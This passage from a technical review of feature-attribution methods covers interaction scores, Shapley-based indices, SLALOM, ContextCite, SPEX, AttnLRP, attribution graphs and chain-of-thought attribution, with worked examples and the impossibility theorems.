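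On the worked model with a baseline of zeros, the interaction of x2 and x3 is 4 and the effect of x1 is 2. The explanation gives these values to {x2, x3} and {x1}, with the pair first.

For the boy on the Titanic, iBreakDown gives 53.5 points to age and class together. The contributions have to sum to about 55.6, so sex gets roughly 2. Break Down gave sex −19 points when it came first in the order, so sex also interacts with the other features, but iBreakDown's explanation does not show this. iBreakDown also combines the separate and joint effects of age and class into one number, a limitation that Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge.

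A simpler check is to draw many random orders and plot the range of each feature's contributions. In the worked model, x1 adds 2 in every order, while x2 adds either 0 or 4 depending on the order. A wide range indicates an interaction but does not show which other feature is involved.

### How often interactions appear

Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 classification datasets. On each they trained a random forest and three gradient-boosted models, whose trees had one, two or three levels of splits, and explained 50 predictions per model. They put the share of explanations that contain an interaction at about 71%, but the counts they list for each dataset add up to only 36%:

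| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, one level | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, two levels | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, three levels | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |
| **All models** | **2,036 of 5,600** | **36%** |

Interactions are still common by the lower figure, but it does not show that most of the explanations contained one. The rates also varied greatly between datasets. No random forest explanation contained an interaction on two of them, and all 50 did on two others.

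The 205 cases in the top row are surprising, because trees with a single split add up to a model without interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute them to correlated features. Another possible cause is the conversion of log-odds into a probability. If two features each add 2 to log-odds of 0, either alone raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but both together raise it only to 0.98. The separate gains of 0.38 do not add up to the joint gain of 0.48, although the log-odds are additive. Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability would remove interactions of this kind.

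### How large the error has to be

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, calculated how badly one weight per feature must fail on some simple polynomials. They use two measures:

- **Insertion error:** add a set of features to an input of zeros, and compare the change in the output with the sum of their weights.
- **Deletion error:** remove a set of features from the full input, and compare the drop with the sum of their weights.

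Each error is a total over all 2^d subsets of the d features. The scores can be any numbers, so the bounds apply to every method that gives each feature one score and adds the scores.

We can derive such a bound for the worked model. Suppose x1 is absent and the weights of x2 and x3 are a and b. The errors for x2 alone, x3 alone and both together are |a|, |b| and |4 − a − b|. The terms inside the absolute values sum to 4, so these errors total at least 4. By a similar argument, the four masks that include x1 add at least another 4. The total insertion error is therefore at least 8 for any choice of weights, and the Shapley values give exactly 8.

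For a product of d features that are all 1, removing any one feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing all of them. Each weight should therefore be 1, but the weights should also sum to 1, which is impossible when d is greater than 1. This product is an easy case for insertion, because weights of zero are wrong only for the full set. You and colleagues therefore use the sum of two products that share some features for insertion.

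They prove that a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, yields a valid lower bound for each case. They solved the programmes for 2 to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to the results, but they state the growth of the bounds as a conjecture and do not prove it.

The total error also grows more slowly than the number of feature sets. The curve for deletion rises from about 240 at ten features to about 185,000 at twenty, but the number of sets rises from 1,024 to more than a million, so the average error per set falls from about 0.23 to 0.18. For insertion, setting all weights to zero already keeps the total error down to 2·2^(d/3) for d features. With 18 features, the total is 128 across 262,144 sets, or less than 0.001 per set. These totals are not enough to support the conclusion of You et al. that models with one term per feature are fundamentally incapable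 of handling high-dimensional data.

They prove in full that if a polynomial has m terms, each on a different group of features, then m group weights are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. In the worked model, weights of 2 for {x1} and 4 for {x2, x3} reproduce all eight outputs. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but a user still has to find them.

Sum-of-Parts tries to learn the groups. For each input, one component picks up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features. An existing network makes a prediction from each group alone, and another component weights and adds these predictions. The group contributions sum exactly to the final prediction, but that prediction comes from the new combined model, not from the existing network alone.

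### Adding terms for groups

A user who wants to explain the original model can keep the sum and give groups their own terms. The term for a set S is an alternating sum over its subsets T:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

For a pair of features, the interaction term is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the joint effect minus the separate ones. In the worked model, the term is 2 for x1, 4 for the pair {x2, x3} and 0 for every other set. The model's output for any mask is the sum of the terms for all sets whose features are all present. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in its set.

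The terms still depend on how the value function handles absent features:

| Rule for absent features | No features | x1 | x2 | x3 | x2 and x3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Baseline (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average over inputs of 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows explain the same prediction and sum to 6. With the baseline (0, 1, 0), the interaction disappears because x2 is already at its final value. An interaction score, like a feature score, therefore describes a comparison between the input and a baseline. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that each standard rule for handling absent features corresponds to exactly one way of splitting the model into feature and interaction terms.

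The dispute over correlated features also applies to interaction scores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that the Shapley-Taylor index, a popular interaction score, gives zero to a feature that the model ignores if the index is computed with the interventional average, but not if it is computed with the conditional average.

### Stopping at pairs

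The full decomposition has up to 2^d terms, so most methods stop at pairs and fold larger interactions into the smaller terms. They do this in different ways:

- **SHAP interaction values**, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, average each pair's interaction over the sets of other features that might be present. They then subtract half of it from each partner's Shapley value.
- **The Shapley-Taylor index** gives each feature only its effect when added alone to the baseline. The pairs share everything else. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines their scores as averages over random orders of the features.
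- **Faith-Shap** extends Kernel SHAP. It fits a formula with a term for each feature and each pair, using the same weights for the masks and an exact match at the baseline and the explained input.

On the worked model, all three give 2 to x1, 4 to the pair {x2, x3} and 0 to everything else. They differ when the model contains larger interactions. For the product x1·x2·x3·x4 at (1, 1, 1, 1), they give these scores:

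| Method | Each of the 4 features | Each of the 6 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.17 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | 0.30 |

Each row sums to the output of 1. Some scores are negative even though no feature lowers the output, because they offset pair scores that would otherwise bring the total above 1.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) shows that the four properties behind the Shapley value no longer determine a unique score when extended to pairs, so each index needs another requirement. Shapley-Taylor adds a rule that pushes large interactions into the largest groups the user allows. Faith-Shap requires the closest weighted fit to the model.

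Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap with an example in which eleven people can work on a task. One person alone earns nothing. In a larger group, each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.2 on average because the two may not cooperate. All eleven people form 55 pairs, so together they earn 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to calculate the payoff. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair. If each pair subtracts only 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives the pairs a positive score, as though working together helped.

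The example shows that effects measured only at the baseline can miss most of a model's behaviour. The Shapley-Taylor scores for individuals are still correct, since a person working alone adds nothing. A user who wants to know what each feature does on its own may prefer these scores.

### The link to generalised additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg place these scores on a scale from ordinary Shapley values, through SHAP interaction values, to the full decomposition. They prove that if a model has no interactions among more than n features, scores that allow groups of up to n features recover the model's component functions exactly. This holds for SHAP interaction values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, so all three agree on the worked model. The result holds with the interventional average however strongly the features are correlated, but with the conditional average it requires independent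 features.

Ordinary Shapley values completely explain a generalised additive model without interactions, even if its functions are highly nonlinear. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model and plotted Kernel SHAP scores for one feature against the feature's value. The points lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. In a model with interactions, inputs with the same value of a feature can get different scores, so the points scatter around a curve. The spread shrinks as the explanation allows for interactions among larger groups of features.

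They also compared the amount of interaction in several kinds of classifier with their accuracy. Additive models without interactions were fairly accurate, although on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of similar training examples, contained very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive models. Large interaction terms therefore don't indicate that a model has found something useful.

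Interactions among several features are difficult to estimate, even when there are few features in total. Bordt and von Luxburg used a checkerboard function whose output depends on k features jointly and on no smaller group. They could estimate the interaction precisely for three features, given enough samples. For seven, they could detect it reliably, but no practical number of samples was enough to measure it precisely. With too few samples, the estimates included interactions among smaller groups of features, which the function does not have.

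### A test on models with known terms

Recovery theorems apply to exact scores. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested the scores that software returns. They generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 features and interactions among up to three of them. Each formula was a sum of terms, so they knew how much every term contributed to a prediction.

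The explanations had only one score per feature, so when a formula contained a joint term for x1 and x2, the researchers added the scores of x1 and x2 and compared the total with that term. They tested five methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and SHAPR (a version of SHAP that uses the conditional average). Errors grew for all five as the formulas included more features and more and larger interactions. Kernel SHAP had the smallest errors.

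Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the methods eventually fail, especially when features interact. For Kernel SHAP, however, the test does not detect the main fault of additive scores, because the total for x1 and x2 is correct even if it hides the fact that they work only together. By linearity and completeness, exact interventional Shapley values would pass the test for every formula, however large the interactions, if both sides used the same reference data. Kernel SHAP's errors therefore more likely come from sampling and from the summary of 100 reference points it used.

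LIME can fail this test even when features don't interact. The researchers multiplied each LIME coefficient by the feature's value to get a contribution, which is accurate only for linear terms. For the term x² at x = 1, a close linear fit has a slope of 2, so the calculated contribution is 2 instead of 1. LIME also returned explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for Kernel SHAP. The formulas LIME explained were mostly the simpler ones, so its average error looks better than it should.

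The experiments on real data used additive models and neural networks with a known additive structure. They measured the cosine distance between the explained and true contributions, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. Kernel SHAP's average distance was at most 0.003 on three tabular datasets and 0.049 on images of digits. LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. Some explanations had scores that added up to nearly the right output but had the wrong contributions, so matching the output is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

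### The number of terms and the burden on readers

Group terms make an explanation more accurate, but their number rises quickly:

| Features | Single features and pairs | With groups of three | With all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 465 | 4,525 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Many of these terms may be zero, as most are in the worked model, but a method has to find the nonzero ones. Some methods for language models therefore search a long prompt for the few interactions that matter.

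Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, raises this problem and adds that interaction scores are hard to interpret next to ordinary feature scores. Oh proposes shuffling features to separate main effects from interactions. A feature's main effect is how much the output drops when its value is shuffled, and a pair's interaction is the drop when both are shuffled, minus their two main effects. A positive interaction is supposed to mean that the features reinforce each other, and a negative one that they weaken each other.

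The worked model casts doubt on that reading. If features are replaced with baseline zeros instead of shuffled values, the main effects of x2 and x3 are 4 each, and removing both also lowers the output by 4. Their interaction is 4 − 8 = −4, which would count as suppression under the method, although neither feature has any effect without the other. The score is negative because each "main effect" already includes the whole joint effect. The sign of an interaction score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the method adds features to a baseline or removes them from the input.

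Adding terms for pairs of features does not always reduce an additive model's error much. Tan and colleagues trained additive models to imitate neural networks on five datasets, with and without these terms. On bike rental data, the pair terms reduced the error from 0.98 to 0.60, while the network's own error was 0.38. On loan data, they reduced it from 2.35 to 2.13, while the network's error was 1.91. On the other three datasets, they made almost no difference.

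They also asked 50 people with some training in machine learning to answer questions about the bike-rental network. Each person saw one kind of explanation. Among those who saw an explanation with five features, either as one curve per feature or as a decision tree with four levels, the results were:

| | Five curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
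| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The additive curves were easier to use than the tree, although only the tree can show interactions. With only two features, the tree was better for one task. Everyone who saw it worked out how a change in temperature would alter the prediction, compared with 14% of those who saw the curves. The groups were small, and nobody saw interaction scores, so it is unclear whether a short list of pairs of interacting features would help or confuse readers.

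## Attribution for transformers and language models

Most models in the previous sections had at most a few hundred features, or took images whose pixels a user could group into patches. A language model can take thousands of tokens as input, where each token is a word or piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, networks built around attention layers. These layers combine tokens in a way that makes additive scores less accurate, and many methods need a lot of computation to handle so many tokens. The choice of method also depends on access, because some developers release their models' weights and others offer only an interface that returns outputs.

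### Why attention does not add

Because attention weights sum to 1, an attention layer averages the tokens' internal representations. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that this averaging prevents a transformer from computing an additive function of its tokens, in which each token adds a fixed amount to the output.

The proof uses repeated words. Suppose each "perfect" in a review should add 1.5 to the log-odds of a positive rating, so one copy adds 1.5 and ten add 15. In a transformer, all the copies have the same representation, and the average of identical representations is the same however many there are. The next step therefore receives the same numbers for one copy as for ten. This holds at every layer, so the output is also the same, and a deeper network does not help. The only exceptions are functions that are constant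 or depend only on the first token.

The proof assumes that the model has no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. Real models have them and could in principle use them to count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size is unlikely to learn this, because it would have to undo the averaging for every possible sequence.

They tested this on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with positional embeddings in place. They built sequences from ten words with known weights and drew the labels from the summed weights, so the true relation was additive. After training, they gave the models sequences that contained only the word "perfect", repeated a varying number of times. This test is demanding, because the training sequences had about 15 random words and almost never consisted of one repeated word. Small fully connected networks still came close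 to the correct output, which rises linearly with the number of copies, but the transformers' output hardly changed.

Kernel SHAP scores for "perfect" were too high in short sequences and too low in long ones. This happens because completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output and the baseline. If the output stays 6 above the baseline, three copies of the word get 2 each and six copies get 1 each. These scores describe the transformer correctly, but they mislead a researcher who wants to use the model to learn how words affect ratings in the data.

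The theorem rules out exact additivity across sequences of every length, but most explanations do not need additivity across every length. An explanation of one text only has to match the model on masked versions of that text. If a placeholder replaces each absent token, the length stays fixed, and a layer with equal attention weights returns a sum divided by a constant, which is additive. Real attention weights vary with the tokens, so the accuracy of an additive approximation has to be measured.

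### SLALOM, with two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a stand-in that averages as attention does. SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, gives each token a value v, the log-odds it would produce alone, and an importance s, which determines its share of the attention:

F = Σ αi·vi, where αi = exp(si) / Σj exp(sj)

Suppose that token A has a value of 2 and token B a value of −1, and that B's importance is higher by 1.1, which gives it three times A's weight. Together they have weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so the output is 2 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = −0.25:

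| Text | SLALOM | Sum of the values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| A A | 2 | 4 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| A B | −0.25 | 1 |
| A A B | 0.2 | 3 |

Removing B from "A B" raises the output by 2.25, although B's value is only −1, because B's share of the attention shifts to A.

If a model follows this formula exactly, 2n − 1 queries are enough to find both scores for n different tokens. Querying each token alone gives its value, and querying pairs gives the relative importances. For example, an output of −0.25 for "A B" implies weights of 1/4 and 3/4. This procedure is numerically unstable on real models, so the researchers fit the scores by regression instead. One version queries random pairs of tokens, and the other removes random tokens from the text, as LIME does.

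SLALOM needs only a model's outputs, so it is model-agnostic in the access it requires, but its formula assumes that the model uses attention. Leemann and colleagues tested whether its importance scores could predict which words people had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews. The predictions were better than chance (0.5) for the transformer BLOOM-7.1B (0.71), but not for Mamba-2.8B (0.44), which has no attention layers.

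### Ranking tokens and predicting outputs

To measure fidelity, the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from each text and compared the predicted change in the output with the actual change. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers. The comparison favours SLALOM somewhat, because the researchers had fitted this version of SLALOM on the same kind of removals. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which also learn from masked texts, did about as well as LRP.

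SLALOM had no such advantage in ranking tokens. In a standard deletion test, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 over three models, where lower is better. LRP scored 0.041, LIME 0.094 and Integrated Gradients 0.502. The test is described as insertion in the paper's text and as deletion in the table's caption, but both kinds of test depend only on how the tokens are ranked.

SHAP is good enough for finding the five most important words in a review. Its scores are less reliable for predicting how far the log-odds would fall if someone deleted those words, because the remaining words would get more attention.

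The methods also differ in speed. With 5,000 masks per text, Kernel SHAP took 11.6 seconds, LIME took 3.9 seconds, and the two versions of SLALOM took 2.0 and 3.8 seconds. LRP took 0.02 seconds, but it needs access to the model's internals.

### ContextCite

Users often give a language model a long context, such as a set of news articles, and want to know which parts led to a statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer this with a simple linear fit:

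1. Delete a random set of sentences from the context.
2. Query the model for the probability of its original answer, given the shortened context.
3. Convert this probability into log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.
4. After enough repetitions, fit a linear formula with the lasso and use its coefficients as the sentences' scores.

This method is close to LIME with equal weights for all masks. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. An accurate fit took only 32 queries, compared with the 98 needed to remove one sentence at a time.

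The method needs few queries because few sentences strongly affect the answer. In this example, only two did, and removing both had close to the same effect as the sum of removing each alone. An additive model can therefore approximate a transformer well when the parts are whole sentences and most are irrelevant to the answer.

The citations that some chatbots provide point to sentences that support a statement, while ContextCite's scores identify the sentences that caused the model to generate it. ContextCite can therefore identify a sentence that the model misread, even if that sentence does not support the answer. If no sentence has much effect, the model probably relied on its training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to remove irrelevant text, which improved answers on several benchmarks, and to detect text that an attacker had planted.

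ContextCite does not need the model's weights, but it needs an interface that can return the probability of an answer the user supplies, not just newly generated text.

### Shapley values for long texts

Shapley values are hard to estimate for hundreds of tokens, and they can predict a language model's outputs poorly. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which SHAP had an R² below zero. R² is the share of the variation in outputs across random masks that a method predicts, so 1 is perfect and a value below zero is worse than always predicting the average output.

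Part of the reason is that Shapley values are not designed to maximise R². On the worked model, 2·x1 + 4·x2·x3, the Shapley values have an R² of 0.5, while the equal-weight linear fit reaches 0.75. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), Shapley values of 1/3 each have an R² of −0.9, while the best linear fit reaches 0.43. Random masks keep about half the tokens, but Kernel SHAP gives most weight to masks that keep nearly all or nearly none. A negative R² shows that the scores predict the model's behaviour poorly when half the text is missing, but the software may still have calculated them correctly.

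Even the best linear fit misses interactions between words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although each word is negative without the other.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for such interactions in texts of up to about 1,000 features. Checking every group of features would be impractical at this length.

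SPEX rewrites the model's output as a sum of products of signs. Let s be +1 for a present feature and −1 for an absent one. The worked model then becomes:

f = 2 + s1 + s2 + s3 + s2·s3

Every value function can take this form, with up to 2^d terms for d features. SPEX relies on most of these terms being close to zero in language models. It uses masks that reveal only the sums of groups of terms. Since few terms are large, many groups contain just one large term. SPEX then repeats the queries with certain features switched on or off. A switch reverses the sign of a term if it changes an odd number of that term's features, so the pattern of reversals identifies the features in the large term. Error-correcting codes use the same mathematics to locate damaged bits in a message.

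The number of queries SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of the text's length, from about 20,000 for 100 features to about 30,000 for 1,000. On long inputs, its fidelity was up to 20% higher than that of methods that give each feature a single score. Users can calculate Shapley values and other scores from the terms SPEX finds.

In one example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true, the model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction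 fits this explanation but does not prove it.

ProxySPEX cuts the number of queries about tenfold. Butler and colleagues noticed that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same features, as s2·s3 comes with s2 and s3 in the worked model. Gradient-boosted trees learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks, trains the trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe the outputs in two of the tasks.

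On four datasets, ProxySPEX had 15% to 25% higher fidelity than a lasso fit with one score per feature. With the same number of queries, SPEX often did worse than the lasso, so searching for interactions helps only with enough data. ProxySPEX also has difficulty with interactions that appear without their smaller parts. For example, a model that outputs 1 only if exactly one of two words is present has a term for the pair but none for either word alone.

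The number of queries therefore depends heavily on what the user wants to know:

| Method | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | One score per sentence | 32 for 98 sentences |
| Kernel SHAP, as Leemann and colleagues ran it | One score per token | 5,000 per text |
| ProxySPEX | Scores for groups of features | About 2,000 for 100 features |
| SPEX | Scores for groups of features | About 20,000 for 100 features |

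### Relevance propagation through attention

A user with the model's weights can avoid most of these queries by using LRP, but its basic rules do not cover several operations in a transformer. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add rules for three of them:

- **Products:** an attention layer multiplies attention weights by token representations. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance.
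- **Softmax:** this function turns raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1. AttnLRP replaces it with a linear approximation at the explained input, including a constant term.
- **Normalisation:** these layers divide a representation by a measure of its size. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant.

The constant term in the softmax rule absorbs some relevance, so the tokens' scores need not sum to the output. For instance, if the raw attention scores are all zero, those scores receive no relevance. *Revisiting LRP* identifies another gap: earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the relevance of positional embeddings.

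AttnLRP takes about two forward passes and one backward pass when it saves memory by recomputing activations. Removing tokens one at a time takes one forward pass per token, so a 1,000-token text takes 1,000 passes.

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of their scores, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. They also checked whether the highest-scoring token lay in the correct answer to a reading question:

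| Method | Film reviews, LLaMA 2-7b | Next word, LLaMA 2-7b | Reading questions, Mixtral 8x7b | Reading questions, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |

AttnLRP did best or tied for best in every column. However, AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, overlapped more with the whole answer on Mixtral (0.83 against 0.72). Achtibat and colleagues did not run Kernel SHAP on the language models because it required too much computation.

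CP-LRP, an earlier method, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the token representations. You et al., who showed that AttnLRP's product rule depends on the order of multiplication, found that CP-LRP's scores on BERT agreed more closely than AttnLRP's with the effect of removing each word. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers. This finding is compatible with the deletion-test result, because a deletion test removes many words in sequence, while You et al. removed only one at a time.

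### Attribution graphs

LRP traces an output back to the input tokens, while an attribution graph also shows the intermediate steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed these graphs to study how language models produce particular answers (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

A transformer has layers of neurons between its attention layers, and many of these neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A cross-layer transcoder is a model trained to replace these layers. It reproduces their outputs using a much larger set of internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as the start of an acronym.

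For each prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

With these parts frozen, the model is linear between features, so what each internal feature receives is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier ones. Suppose three earlier features have activations of 2, 1 and 4, and their connections to a later feature have weights of 1.5, −1 and 0.25. They contribute 3, −1 and 1. If an error term adds 0.5, the later feature receives 3.5, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. Each feature's contribution is a gradient multiplied by an activation, as in gradient × input.

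In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and then to the answer. The researchers simplify such graphs by removing minor features and connections, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. A simplified graph can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

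### Where the substitute differs from the model

Without prompt-specific adjustments, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text may be different. The error terms correct the output but have no inputs, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced further.

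Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why information moves from one token to another, only what information moves. In the acronym example, "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention weights too.

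The error terms guarantee that the substitute model's output matches the original's, so the match does not show that both models compute it in the same way. For a more informative test, the researchers changed the strength of individual features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The effects were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

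Anthropic released a library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Training a substitute still takes considerable computation. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports 17 hours on eight H100 processors for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Its substitutes explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the outputs of the layers they replaced. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only the late layers of an image transformer kept accuracy close to the original, but replacing all layers for all parts of the image reduced accuracy.

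### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a user may want to know how the steps affect both one another and the answer.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which removes one step or one part of the question at a time and measures how much less likely each later step becomes. One forward pass per removal gives the effects on all later steps, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of steps. The method needs the reasoning text and its token probabilities, but not the model's weights.

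AttriCoT fits a linear formula to these effects. If it removes each step only once and does not penalise large coefficients, the best fit gives each step exactly the drop that its removal causes. The method is then the same as occlusion, and its scores count joint effects more than once, although the linear formula makes it look additive.

The researchers compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that also masks one sentence at a time, and with asking language models to rank the steps. They removed up to 20% of the preceding steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the fall in the log-probability of later steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were as follows, with higher numbers better:

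| Reasoning model | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors, better version | Best ranking by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231 | 196 | 136 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 217 | 182 | 154 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 139 | 123 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 167 | 161 | 72 |

AttriCoT also came first on the other four datasets, except for one model on logic puzzles, where Thought Anchors was ahead by less than 1%. The test suits AttriCoT, which measures the same log-probabilities that determine the result, while Thought Anchors measures changes in the whole distribution of possible tokens. The poor results for rankings by language models are more striking, since even GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did badly at identifying which steps mattered.

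Access to the weights did not help in this comparison. A variant that used less compute, by switching off attention to a step in only one layer, scored between 56 and 111. Also removing pairs of steps doubled the number of passes but improved AttriCoT's scores on GSM8K by less than 1%.

According to the scores, reliance on the question was also high at the start of the reasoning, fell, and rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through, peaking later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer, but have not yet tested this. Their method keeps the later text fixed, so it cannot show what a model would have written without a given step. It measures how the written steps affect one another, not whether they match the model's internal reasoning.

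Gradient-based methods can also score reasoning steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients to pick out a core set of steps. All three gave similar results, though Integrated Gradients found slightly smaller sets and needed much more computation. The paper computed Integrated Gradients with only five points along the path, so a finer calculation might differ more from the plain gradient.

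## What attributions allow a user to conclude about a model

Raising a feature that has a positive score can lower the output, although people often read the score as a sign that the output would rise. This can happen even in a model with one feature, such as f(x) = 3x − x² at x = 2, with a baseline of 0. The output is 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so every complete method must give x a score of +2. But the curve peaks at x = 1.5, so raising x from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output to 1.89.

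The model f(x) = x has the same outputs as the first model at 2 and at 0, so x again scores +2. Here, raising x does raise the output. A user who sees only the prediction and the score cannot tell the two models apart. The gradient distinguishes them, because it is −1 for the first model and 1 for the second.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear, the best-known examples being Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

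They treat the user's question as a choice between two possible behaviours, g0 and g1, of the output when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. For instance, the output might rise with the feature under g0 and fall under g1. The user has to choose from the scores alone. Two numbers measure how well a decision rule works:

- **Specificity** is the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models that behave like g0.
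- **Sensitivity** is its lowest chance of being right among all models that behave like g1.

For any complete and linear method and any decision rule, the theorem gives:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering g0 gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than these guesses.

The theorem requires some of the baseline data to lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about. It also requires the class of possible models to include functions that follow g0 or g1 within that range and continue as straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

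The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it far away. For a single feature and a single baseline, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Tilting the line outside the range changes the baseline output, and so sets the score to any chosen value. The models below all output 2 at x = 2. They follow the given formula between 1.5 and 2.5, and a straight line connects that stretch to the baseline at 0:

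| Model between 1.5 and 2.5 | Near the input, the output | Output at 0 | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | rises | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | stays the same | 0 | 2 |
| 4 − x | falls | 0 | 2 |
| x | rises | 5 | −3 |

Three different behaviours get the same score, and one behaviour gets two scores with opposite signs. The proof extends to many features by giving the other features no effect, which by linearity leaves the score of x unchanged.

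A score of zero is no safer to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. But their theorem applies to features that vary continuously, and keeping or dropping a criterion is a yes-or-no choice. The bigger risk with such choices is that interactions cancel out, which can also give an important feature a score of zero.

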